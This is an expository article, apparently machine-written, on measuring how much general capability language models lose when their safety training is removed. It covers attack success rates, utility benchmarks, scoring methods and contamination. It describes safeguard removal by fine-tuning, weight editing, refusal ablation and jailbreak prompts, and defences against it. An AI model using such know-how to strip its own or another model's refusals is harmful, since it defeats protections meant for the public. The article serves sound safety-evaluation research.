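# Measuring capability loss after safety removal with small benchmark suites

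## What is compared, and why capability loss matters

In research on language model safety, capability loss is the drop in a model's general competence when someone disables its safety training. Researchers usually estimate it by giving the model the same short tests before and after the change and comparing the scores. A typical suite consists of CoLA, RTE, WinoGrande, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, which cover grammar, inference, common sense and school science. These tests take little compute to run, and the evidence for a paper's claim that "utility is preserved" is often little more than a handful of such scores.

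A language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing, and it acquires most of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge, at that stage. Developers then train it to be helpful and harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the principal method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators rate the model's outputs and training makes the kind they rate well more likely. Models learn to refuse harmful requests in this way. For example, a model asked to plan a fraud replies that it cannot help, though it may have all the knowledge needed to do so.

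Safety removal means any change that makes a model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. People do this by training the model further, by editing its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or its internal activity while it runs, or by writing prompts that get past the refusal. Some companies that keep their weights private still let customers train a model further on the company's servers. Editing requires access to the weights, which many developers publish. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already tuned thousands of these "open-weight" text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The original model is the safety-trained model before the change, and the modified model is the same model afterwards. If the attack is only a prompt, the weights don't change,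 and the "modified model" is the original model run with the attack's wording.

### Two measurements

Studies of safety removal generally report two numbers. The first is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with. The second, which many papers call utility, is the model's score on harmless benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported both for Meta's Llama-2 chat models in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They gave each model 100 harmful instructions to measure its attack success rate, and averaged its accuracy over six tests, including RTE, WinoGrande, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, to measure utility.

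Attack success rate alone would have been misleading in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. They counted an attack as successful when the reply contained none of the stock phrases of refusal, so a model that produced only gibberish would count as fully compliant. Something close to this happened when a crude removal wiped out the smaller model's refusals and also lowered its average accuracy on six tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Random guessing would average about 0.375, because three of the tests offer two answers per question and the other three mostly offer four. The modified model therefore had no measurable ability left on those tests. Wei and colleagues suggest that such an edit damages the model's ability to write grammatical text, and that the refusals are lost along with that ability.

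It helps to judge the quality of replies as well as check for refusals. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one family of attacks at 96.0% when they checked only for missing refusal phrases, and at 2.7% when another language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) had already argued that a reply without a refusal is not necessarily useful, and reported that prompts which get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable.

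Still, a convincing answer can be wrong. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used the stricter kind of judge and found that Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, could look highly harmful even after its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen from 59% to 18%.

A utility score is also insufficient on its own, because a removal that did nothing would leave it unchanged. A study should report both the attack success rate and the utility score for the same modified model. If the attack success rate comes from the most aggressive version of an edit and the utility score from the gentlest, the two numbers don't describe any single model.

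Researchers still measure compliance with unsafe prompts and general ability together. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. They count the tampering as successful only if the model complies more often with unsafe prompts and largely keeps its general ability. In their main results, they allow a loss of at most a tenth of the original MMLU-Pro score.

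### Accuracy and paired comparison

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Take an invented benchmark of ten questions, put to both models.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Modified model | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong |

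The original model gets seven of ten items right and the modified model gets six, so accuracy falls 10 points, from 70% to 60%. A paper that prints only totals would report just these figures.

A paired comparison checks the two models' answers question by question. Here the modified model lost questions 5, 6 and 7 and gained questions 8 and 9. Each of these five is a flip, a question that only one of the two models answers correctly. The same totals could have come from as few as one flip or as many as seven, so the totals don't show whether the edit barely affected the model's answers or left the two models disagreeing on most of the test.

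Pairing is possible only if both models answered the same questions and their individual answers were saved. Pairing is worth the disk space because questions vary in difficulty, and when both models answer the same set, neither can score higher by getting easier questions.

### What the utility figure is for

The most obvious use of measuring capability loss is to judge whether a stripped model would be useful to someone who means harm. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, argues that a model's capability limits the help it could give, and its guardrails determine how much of that help it will give. He adds that "confident nonsense carries no uplift." Hadley wants evaluators to measure willingness and uplift separately, since a model that agrees to help but answers badly fails differently from one that reliably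 refuses.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. For example, a hypothetical model that complies 4% of the time and scores 60% on the test gets 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.024. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95% and leaves its accuracy unchanged, the product rises to 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. If the removal also halves its accuracy to 30%, the product is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285.

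The estimate is much too high for models with almost no capability left. The test offers four options, so a model that guessed at random would still score about 25% and get a product of 0.24. Multiplying the two factors still makes sense, because the danger is close to zero if either factor is.

Developers now have a practical reason to measure capability loss before they publish a model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it after further training, and to estimate in advance the "safety gap" between the intact model and the version with its safeguards removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this gap widens as models grow. A general utility score gives only a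 rough estimate of the gap, because ability in school science differs from ability on the tasks the model used to refuse.

The utility figure is also the main evidence on a more theoretical question, whether refusal and general ability depend on the same parts of the model. If they do, any edit that removes one should damage the other. If they don't, a careful edit could remove refusal without changing the benchmark scores.

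Wei and colleagues found evidence that safety can be separated from general capability. When they removed only the parts that mattered to safety and not to general tasks, less than 3% of the weights, the attack success rate came close to 100% while average accuracy stayed above 0.5. One variant complied with 71% of harmful requests in ordinary use, and its average accuracy was 0.58, the same as the original model's to two decimal places.

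Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) came to a different view in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, after experiments on five models from the Llama and Qwen families. In one experiment, they trained models on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful examples, then tried to filter out the harmful part of the weight change by removing the directions most associated with safety training. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy on mathematics, with no sign that the filter removed harm selectively. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) gives an intuitive reason to expect some overlap between safety and capability, which Wei and colleagues also acknowledge: a model must understand a harmful request before it can refuse it.

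These results conflict less than they seem to. Some edits can reduce general ability far less than others even if safety and general ability can't be cleanly separated in the weights. The two groups also measured utility differently. Wei and colleagues averaged tests in which the model picks from a few given answers, while Ponkshe and colleagues used mathematics problems that the model has to work through to a final answer. An edit could appear harmless on the easier tests but lower scores on the harder ones, so a finding that safety and ability are separable partly reflects what the tests can detect.

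Defenders, by contrast, want the capability loss to be large. Casper and colleagues state that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so a defence can at best make tampering onerous. One way to do that is to make tampering damage the model's capability. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, prepare a model so that training it on harmful examples also wrecks its general performance, an idea they credit to earlier work by Henderson and colleagues. They report a harmfulness score and an average over four ordinary benchmarks. Their models stayed largely harmless under mild attacks and became unusable under heavy ones.

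*CTRAP* (2025) describes a similar trap, in which the attacked model ends up printing the word "error" whatever the input. A check for refusal phrases alone would probably score this as a fully successful attack, even though the model is ruined.

Evaluating a defence means reporting two losses. Capability should drop only slightly from the undefended model to the defended one, because ordinary users bear that loss, but it should drop sharply from the defended model to the attacked one. Casper and colleagues observe that defences which withstand repeated retraining tend to greatly reduce general knowledge and fluency, so the loss to ordinary users deserves at least as much scrutiny as the loss to attackers. Researchers still check the ordinary user's loss with short benchmarks. *Addition by Subtraction*, a defence study from November 2026, lists the change on ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande and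 three other tests for each of four models. Hadley judges that no open-weight laboratory has convincingly shown in public a refusal that an attacker cannot remove without destroying the capability that made the model worth taking.

### One modified model, or a method

One careful comparison can support the claim that a modified model scores two points lower on RTE than the original, because the claim covers only those two sets of weights. The claim that refusal ablation (editing a model's internals to suppress refusal without retraining) lowers RTE scores by about two points is about a method, so it needs tests on several original models and, where the method has settings to choose, several choices of them. Papers easily shift from the first claim to the second, often between the results and the abstract.

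The measured effect of a defence can vary from model to model. In *Addition by Subtraction*, the same defence lowered the ARC-Challenge score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 3.67 points and raised that of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 0.60. On WinoGrande, it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 3.00 points and lowered Gemma-2-2B-IT's by 1.50. Some of that spread may well be noise, but testing only one model would have led to a different conclusion about what the method does.

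Attack settings matter at least as much. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations for each pairing of a small model with an attack. Qwen3-8B collapsed under the configuration they chose solely to maximise harmfulness. When they capped capability loss at a tenth, they chose a different configuration for the same model and attack.

A single modified model that keeps its scores shows that a method can preserve general ability, at least as far as the tests measure it, but a model that loses them shows only that one attempt went badly, and a determined attacker will make more than one. A claim that a method must do damage therefore requires a serious search for settings that avoid it. It also matters how many kinds of model are tested. Dombrowski and colleagues tested two model families at a range of sizes and report that refusal ablation preserves the quality of answers to harmless questions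 better than further training does. Wei and colleagues could test only the two Llama-2 chat models, and they warn that other safety-trained models might behave differently.

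## Choosing the benchmarks: what the five test

Linguists and computer scientists released the usual suite's five tests in 2018 and 2019 to measure how well software handled language and reasoning. Researchers studying safety removal adopted them later. The parts normally used contain 4,259 questions in total, each with one right answer among a few options. In the table, the guessing score is the best score a model could get without using the content of the question.

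| Benchmark | Ability tested | Split normally used | Questions | Guessing score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Telling acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones | Development | 1,043 | about 69% | 87% |
| RTE | Judging whether one text implies another | Development | 277 | about 50% | 93.6% |
| WinoGrande | Using common sense to fill a gap in a sentence | Development | 1,267 | 50% | 94.1% |
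| OpenBookQA | Applying an elementary science fact to a new situation | Test | 500 | 25% | 91.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | Answering the harder questions from school science exams | Test | 1,172 | 25% | none in the original paper |

Benchmark makers usually divide their questions into a training set, a development set for tuning and a test set for the final score. The test answers for CoLA, RTE and WinoGrande are not public, so researchers score models on the development sets instead. *WinoWhat* (2025), a reworded version of WinoGrande, uses the development set for this reason. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge have public test answers.

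Readers can often work out from a printed score which set the researchers used. *QK-Wanda* (2026), a paper on shrinking models, lists an RTE accuracy of 81.23%, which is 225 right answers out of 277, and a WinoGrande accuracy of 75.61%, which is 958 out of 1,267. If no whole number of right answers gives the printed score, the researchers probably used another set, used only part of this one, or averaged several runs. Readers can't use this method to tell OpenBookQA's development set from its test set, because both have 500 questions.

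### Three tests of language and common sense

CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, tests grammatical judgement. The model reads one sentence and decides whether a native speaker would accept it. For example, "The nurse woke the baby" is acceptable and "The nurse slept the baby" is not. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics textbooks, articles and other works, and kept the original authors' labels wherever they could. Linguists write such examples to make a point about grammar, so an unacceptable one usually has a single identifiable fault. The development set has 527 sentences from the same works as the training set and 516 from other works.

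In each question of RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), the model reads two texts and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "After eleven years in Lyon, the firm moved its head office to Turin" implies that the firm once had its head office in Lyon, but not that the firm began there. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language tasks, merged the data from four earlier competitions, which used news and Wikipedia text. Some of the competitions had separate labels for statements that the first text contradicts and statements that it leaves open. *GLUE* labels both "not entailed", so there are only two possible answers. RTE is by far the smallest of the five tests, and one question moves its score by 0.36 points.

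WinoGrande uses sentences that are hard to complete without some knowledge of the world. In "Marta asked Ruth for help with the tax form because _ found it confusing", the gap stands for Marta, but it would stand for Ruth if "easy" replaced "confusing". To build it, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write such pairs and had three other workers check each question. About 53,000 of 77,000 questions passed.

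They then removed questions with statistical giveaways. An existing language model converted each question into a list of numbers, and 64 simple classifiers, each trained on a random sample of the questions, predicted the answer from those numbers alone. Each round removed up to 500 of the questions that the classifiers got right at least three quarters of the time, and the rounds continued until few such questions remained. This left 12,282 questions, of which 1,267 form the development set.

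### Two tests of school science

OpenBookQA is modelled on open-book exams. The "book" is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts, and each question requires combining one of them with everyday knowledge. For example, the fact that friction produces heat might lead to a question about how a hiker could warm cold hands, with "rub them together" as the right answer and "hold them still" as one of three wrong ones. Researchers who use OpenBookQA as a quick capability check normally leave out the list, so the model has to recall the fact.

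For *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018), Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues had crowdworkers write the questions and revise each one until two simple programs failed to answer it. One program searched a large collection of text for the answer, and the other relied on word association. They kept a question only if at least four of five other workers answered it correctly. An expert then screened the development and test sets.

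ARC-Challenge uses questions from real school exams, mostly for pupils aged 8 to 13. A typical question might describe drops of water forming on the outside of a cold glass and ask where they came from (the surrounding air). In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) gathered 7,787 exam questions and put 2,590 of them in the Challenge set because a search program and a word-association program both got them wrong. The Challenge set's test portion has 1,172 questions. Most questions have four options and a few have three or five, so the expected score from guessing is 25.02%. None of the systems they tested in 2018 did significantly better than that.

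### What the human scores mean

The human scores in the table aren't comparable with one another. CoLA's 87% is the majority verdict of five linguistics PhD students on 200 sentences. For RTE, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, then took the majority of five answers per question. WinoGrande's figure is a majority of three workers. OpenBookQA's is an estimate of a single worker's average accuracy. It reuses the answers that decided which questions stayed in the set, and because at least four in five workers had to answer a question correctly for it to stay, the average can't be below 80%. Mihaylov and colleagues subtracted three points to be cautious, and fresh answers to 100 of the test questions gave 91.6%, almost the same figure.

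*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues more generally that such human baselines are unreliable. This matters little when comparing an original model with a modified one, because the human score is then only a rough guide to the highest score the test allows.

### Why guessing scores 69% on CoLA

Most of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would score about 69%, compared with 50% for choosing between the two possible answers at random. *QFrCoLA* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2025), a study of similar tests in eight languages, gives the proportions of acceptable sentences in the two halves of CoLA's development set as 69.26% and 68.60%.

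CoLA leaves little room to measure a loss. The gap between guessing and the human score is about 18 points on CoLA, compared with 44 on both RTE and WinoGrande and 67 on OpenBookQA. A model that scores 72% on CoLA has shown very little grammatical judgement, although the same score on WinoGrande would be respectable.

Many models may not reach 69%. Beauchemin and Khoury tested eight large language models without training them on the task ("zero-shot") and found that, on average across the languages, they did worse than always answering "acceptable". An attack can appear to improve such a model. If the original model scores 60% on CoLA and the modified model has lost all ability to judge sentences and calls every one acceptable, accuracy rises by nine points. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring CoLA with the Matthews correlation, on which uninformed guessing gets zero.

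### Where the suite came from

Most of the suite comes from research on pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights to make it smaller and cheaper to run. Pruning researchers need a quick way to tell whether the smaller model still works. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda, a method that deletes weights that are small or usually receive weak input. The paper reported the pruned models' average score on seven zero-shot tasks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), RTE, HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text), WinoGrande, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. *QK-Wanda* still used the same seven in October 2026.

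In 2024, Wei and colleagues adapted Wanda to study safety training and kept six of its seven tests, leaving out ARC-Easy. Later studies of safety removal added CoLA, and the five-test version also drops BoolQ and HellaSwag.

The tests' origin matters because they were used for a different purpose. Pruning studies test whether a model still works after losing a large share of its weights, while many safety edits change the model far less. Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in the pruned layers of LLaMA-2. The seven-task average fell from 59.71% to 56.24% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 67.08% to 67.03% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model may not have needed those weights, or it may have lost abilities these tests don't measure, and the average alone can't show which. Either way, a steady average on tests like these is weak evidence that a much smaller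 edit did no damage.

Not every study uses this suite. In *SEAL*, a study of a defence, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) averaged ARC-Challenge with four tests from outside the suite, which cover school mathematics, broad academic knowledge, common misconceptions and factual recall. They report a capability loss of at most 1.4 points. That figure isn't comparable to a 1.4-point loss on the five-test suite, because the two averages share only one test.

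### The case for and against the suite

Running all five tests is a small job for a single graphics processor, since they come to about 12,000 short texts if the model rates every answer option separately. A script marks the answers, so nobody has to pay annotators or trust a second model's judgement. The questions are harmless, so researchers can publish them together with each model's answers, which they could hardly do with a test of dangerous knowledge. They can also compare new results with those in earlier papers, at least where the question format is the same, since format changes the scores.

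The tests' modest difficulty also helps because researchers often study safety removal on small open-weight models. On a very hard test, such a model would score close to chance even before its safety training was removed, so any loss of capability would be hard to detect. *WinoWhat* lists published WinoGrande scores of 69.2% for the smallest LLaMA-2 model and 80.2% for the largest, both well above the 50% expected from guessing.

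The same easiness is a weakness when testing stronger models, because a loss on harder tasks may not show. Nangia and Bowman found that the best system of May 2019 nearly matched their crowdworkers on CoLA, with a Matthews correlation (multiplied by 100) of 65.4 against the crowdworkers' 66.4.

The suite is also narrow. All of it is in English, and most items are very short. WinoGrande sentences average about 21 words and OpenBookQA questions about 11. The model never has to write a paragraph, do a long calculation, produce working code or keep track of a conversation. Two of the five tests, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, cover school science. Together they supply 39% of the questions and two fifths of the weight in a simple average of the five scores, so a model that lost only its school science would score lower overall than one that lost only its grammar.

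A new comparison could reasonably keep the five tests so that its results can be compared with earlier work, but these tests shouldn't be the only evidence that a model kept its abilities. If there is room for only one science test, ARC-Challenge is a better choice than OpenBookQA because it has more than twice as many questions.

### Wrong labels

CoLA has the clearest evidence of doubtful labels. Warstadt and colleagues found that 13% of the labels in their sample of 200 contradicted the majority judgment of the five linguistics students. They attributed one or two percentage points of this to errors in scanning the original publications. The rest came from missing context or real differences between dialects, so many of these labels are matters of opinion rather than clear mistakes.

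The quality of RTE questions varies with the competition they came from. Nangia and Bowman cite annotator agreement of 80% for the first competition, just under 90% for the second and third, and 97% for the last one in the set. In their own sample, when all five crowdworkers gave the same answer, it differed from the official one 2.6% of the time. For WinoGrande, the majority answer of three workers differs from the official one on about 6% of questions, though some of those differences will be the workers' mistakes. Professional examiners wrote the ARC questions, which is somewhat reassuring, but there's no comparable figure for ARC because it has no human score.

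Wrong labels make a loss look smaller than it is. On a test with two possible answers, a model marked wrong on a mislabelled question has actually answered it correctly. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and the model answers those questions correctly as often as the others, the reported drop is the true drop multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If the 13% of CoLA labels that are disputed are all errors, a true loss of 10 points would appear as 7.4. With RTE's 2.6%, it would appear as about 9.5.

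### Shortcuts

OpenBookQA has a large shortcut, meaning a way to find the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Mihaylov and colleagues trained a small neural network to pick the most plausible option without seeing the question, and it scored 49.6%, almost double the 25% expected from guessing. Another network, which picked the option least like the other three, scored 50.2%. Writers of multiple-choice questions find it hard to invent wrong answers that look as natural as the right one. Both networks were trained on nearly 5,000 questions, so a language model tested without such training may gain less from the same cues. Still, a modified model could score well above 25% while understanding very little of what it was asked.

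WinoGrande's questions are hard to answer from the words around the gap alone. Two language models that Sakaguchi and colleagues trained on only those words scored between 50% and 52.5%, when guessing would score about 50%. But *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) questions what a high score proves. It argues that many of the filtered questions don't meet the rules of the older challenge on which WinoGrande is based, and that one system reached 91.2% "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". If that's right, a drop on WinoGrande shows that the model lost something it used to answer the questions, but not necessarily common sense.

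ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA leave out questions that two particular programs could solve. Those programs' methods therefore don't work on the remaining questions, but a modern language model may have found others that do.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. The five sets have been public for years, and some of the RTE material dates from 2006, so anyone testing a recent model should assume that its training data included at least some of them. Even training on similar questions can raise a score a lot. In experiments by Sakaguchi and colleagues, one language model scored 58.6% on WinoGrande after training on 640 questions and 79.1% after training on 40,938, none of which were test questions.

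Contamination matters less when comparing a model with its own modified version than when comparing two companies' models. The model and its modified version share the same original training, so whatever they memorised there raises both scores. Contamination would be a serious problem between two companies' models, since one may have seen more of the test than the other.

The effect of memorised answers doesn't cancel out completely, however. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a test and gets 70% of the remaining questions right by its own ability. Its score is 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. If an edit lowers its ability to 60% but leaves the memorised answers intact, the score falls to 68%. The true loss of 10 points appears as 8 because the model still gets the memorised questions right. If the edit instead erases the memorised answers and leaves ability untouched, the score falls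 from 76% to 70%, and the model appears to have lost six points of ability.

*WinoWhat* pairs WinoGrande questions with paraphrases, so a researcher can score a model on both versions before and after safety removal. If the score drops only on the original wording, the model has probably lost memorized sentences but kept the skill the questions test.

The comparison is least trustworthy when someone removes the safety training by training the model further. If the new training data include benchmark questions, only the modified model benefits from them, and the gain can hide a real loss of capability. Edits that involve no new training text don't carry this risk. When there is new training data, researchers should search it for the 4,259 benchmark questions before comparing scores.

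## Scoring both models under the same conditions

A researcher needs a rule for deciding whether a model answered a question correctly. One approach is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options or to their letters, and another is to extract an answer from its written reply. The choice of rule alone can move a score by 40 points. Unless both models are scored with the same rule and settings, the difference between their scores may have nothing to do with lost capability.

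### Separate scoring

A model works with tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. To rate an answer of several tokens, the scoring program multiplies their probabilities or, equivalently, adds the logarithms. For a question *q* and an answer made of the tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on:

log P(answer | *q*) = log P(*t*₁ | *q*) + log P(*t*₂ | *q*, *t*₁) + …

The result is a negative number, and the most likely answer is the one whose result is closest to zero. In separate scoring, the program scores each option this way without showing the model the others.

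Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, discusses the question "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?", with "puppy" as one of the options. Suppose the others are a lizard, a chicken and a butterfly, which makes "puppy" the right answer. With invented probabilities, separate scoring might go like this:

| Option | Log-probability | Characters | Log-probability per character | Log-probability without the question | Rise due to the question |
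|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lizard | −7.8 | 6 | −1.30 | −9.0 | 1.2 |
| chicken | −7.0 | 7 | −1.00 | −7.5 | 0.5 |
| puppy | −6.5 | 5 | −1.30 | −8.4 | 1.9 |
| butterfly | −9.9 | 9 | −1.10 | −10.3 | 0.4 |

On the uncorrected log-probabilities, the program picks "puppy" and marks the model right. But uncorrected scores favour short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. Many programs therefore divide the score by the answer's length in characters, tokens or bytes. With that correction, the program here picks "chicken" and marks the same model wrong.

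The correction in the last column subtracts the log-probability the option would have if the model hadn't read the question, so an option scores well only if the question makes it more likely. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for this kind of testing, recommends this correction for ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, whose options often contain unusual phrases. The choice of correction matters a good deal. Borchmann scored Llama 2 70B on OpenBookQA at 48.8% with length correction and 60.0% with the no-question correction.

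The deeper problem with this question is that the model scores each answer without seeing the others, and no correction solves that. If "horse" replaced "butterfly", the right answer would change, but the score for "puppy" would still be −6.5.

### All-options scoring and written replies

In all-options scoring, the prompt lists the four animals next to the letters A to D and ends with "Answer:". The program then compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. If the model gives A (lizard) 5%, B (chicken) 22%, C (puppy) 70% and D (butterfly) 3%, the program records C. Each letter is a single token, so the scores need no length correction. This method also takes less compute. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that separate scoring needs one run of the model per option, or two with the no-question correction.

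A hybrid version lists the options without letters and then rates the full text of each.

In the remaining method, the model writes a reply and a program extracts the answer from it. *Global PIQA* (2025), a common-sense test in more than 100 languages, uses this method for models trained to follow instructions, which include safety-trained chat models. For models without that training, it scores each answer option separately and corrects for length. Written replies come closest to how people use chat models, but the program often extracts the answer incorrectly.

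Accuracy also hides changes in confidence. An edit could lower the probability of the right answer, "C", from 70% to 45% and leave it the top choice, so the question would still count as right. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tracked models during training and found that the probability of the right answer was usually a more informative score than accuracy, though its advantage shrank in larger models. They didn't study edited models. An edit that made a model less confident about everything would also lower this score, so the score works better as a supplement to accuracy than as a replacement.

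### What Borchmann found

For years, researchers mostly used separate scoring for ARC-Challenge. Some developers then switched to all-options scoring but kept reporting the results under the same name. Borchmann found that showing Llama 3.1 70B all the options raised its score from 64% to 93% on ARC-Challenge and from 48% to 89% on OpenBookQA. Borchmann also had GPT-4o sort the ARC-Challenge questions, and it classified 31% of them as hard to answer without the other options. That figure comes from only one model, but questions such as which option has the "greatest mass" are clearly common in school exams.

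Developers rarely said which method they used, so Borchmann ran both and checked which one reproduced the published score. Meta had published 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an apparent gain of more than 35 points. Borchmann got 79.6% and 91.3% when both models could see all the options, a gain of about 12 points.

A strong model with an ARC-Challenge score in the fifties or sixties was probably scored on each option separately, and the same model could score around 90% if it saw all the options together. A three-point drop means something different under each method. Gu and colleagues scored Llama 3 70B at 69.0% with separate scoring and 93.7% with all-options scoring. The model evidently could answer many of the questions that separate scoring marked wrong. Because those questions were already marked wrong, an edit that destroyed the knowledge behind them wouldn't lower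 the separate score.

Weak models have the opposite problem. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, on ARC-Easy, the easier set of ARC questions. The model scored 72.4% with separate scoring and 26.5% with all-options scoring, about what guessing would give. After reading its output, the researchers concluded that the model had failed to follow the lettered format. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern on ARC-Challenge, where the weakest 8 of their 15 models did little better than chance when they had to pick a letter.

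Gu and colleagues run both all-options scoring and separate scoring, then report the better score. That is reasonable for ranking models, but risky for measuring the effect of an edit. If an edit damages a model's ability to use option letters, the original model's better score would come from all-options scoring and the modified model's from separate scoring, so subtracting one from the other would compare two different tests. It's safer to report both scores for both models.

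### Why WinoGrande suits probability scoring

WinoGrande avoids this difficulty because separate scoring suits its questions. In the earlier sentence, "Marta asked Ruth for help with the tax form because _ found it confusing", the program fills the gap with "Marta", then with "Ruth", and each time measures the probability of the words that follow, "found it confusing". Both measurements cover the same words, so length correction can't change the result, as Gu and colleagues note. The program doesn't count the probability of the names themselves, so a common name gets no direct advantage. For all 15 of Gu and colleagues' models, separate scoring did at least as well on WinoGrande as all-options scoring.

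Researchers usually turn CoLA and RTE into questions that all have the same two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". Listing the answers gives the model no extra information, but a general bias towards one answer affects every question. An edit that makes a model more compliant could plausibly also make it more likely to answer "yes", which would change its CoLA score even if its grammatical judgement stayed the same. Counting how often each model gives each answer is a quick way to check for this bias.

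### What to hold fixed

Both models should have the same:

- **Prompt**, down to the spaces. Most models treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens, according to Gu and colleagues, so one stray space can change which probability the program reads. If the attack is itself a prompt, the two prompts should differ only by the attack's wording.
- **Number of examples.** Researchers often put solved questions before the real one. The published ARC-Challenge scores that Gu and colleagues collected used either none or 25. The examples themselves should match too.
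- **Chat template**, meaning the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, along with any standing instructions. *RSI Arena* (2026), in which AI agents trained other models, scored each model with the template its agent had chosen. That suits a contest between finished models, but in a before-and-after comparison it would mix the effect of the template with the effect of the edit.
- **Harness version.** A harness is the program that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. Biderman and colleagues, who develop a widely used one called lm-eval, cite a comparison in which three programs for the same test produced widely different scores and even ranked the models differently.
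- **Numerical precision.** Storing weights with fewer digits saves memory but slightly changes the probabilities. Gu and colleagues advise against 8-bit loading unless it gives identical results. Even the type of processor and the number of questions it handles at once can reverse a near-tie, so some answers may change between runs of the same model.
- **Token limit.** A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer will normally get no credit. *RSI Arena* asked such questions again with a limit of 65,536 tokens.
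- **Answer extraction**, including what happens to replies the program can't read.

Giving both models the same token limit may not be enough if one writes much longer replies. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a study of refusal ablation, capped replies to harmful requests at 512 tokens. Between 11% and 35% of the original models' replies reached the cap, compared with 18% to 88% of the modified models'. Compliant answers to harmful requests are longer than refusals, so the gap on a science test would probably be smaller. Still, the limit should be high enough that neither model reaches it often.

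Young's study also shows how easily evaluation settings change during a long project. It covered ten original models and dozens of modified ones, with benchmarks for knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and coding. Young notes in the results that two of the originals, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B, ran under different settings from their modified versions. In both cases the evaluation script had changed between runs. For Qwen, the later runs also replaced a stray character in the output with a space, unlike the original's run.

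The stray character came from a software fault that affected Gemma-2's output. Young fixed the fault, reran the original Gemma model, and confirmed that the original Qwen model's output didn't contain the character. This rules out the fault as an influence on the Qwen result, but other differences between the versions of the script could still have affected it.

lm-eval's answer extractor for one of the coding tests also had a fault. Young corrected it after running the original Qwen model, so the original's answers would have gone through the faulty extractor and the modified versions' answers through the corrected one. Young had saved the original's answers and could score them again without rerunning the model, which would have been impossible with only the total scores.

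Saving the edited weights can also introduce a mismatch. The modified copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, stored some numbers at 16-bit precision that the original stored at 32-bit, and they left out a few components. Young notes that this difference alone changes the model's probabilities. Researchers can guard against this by saving an unedited copy of the original through the same process and scoring that copy.

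### When the format changes but the knowledge doesn't

Matching settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because safety removal can change the form of a model's answers as well as its capabilities. Suppose both models answer 80% of the questions correctly, but the scoring program can't read 1% of the original's replies and 12% of the modified model's, which are wordier. The program marks unreadable replies wrong, so the original scores about 79% and the modified model about 70%. The measured loss of nine points comes entirely from replies the program couldn't read.

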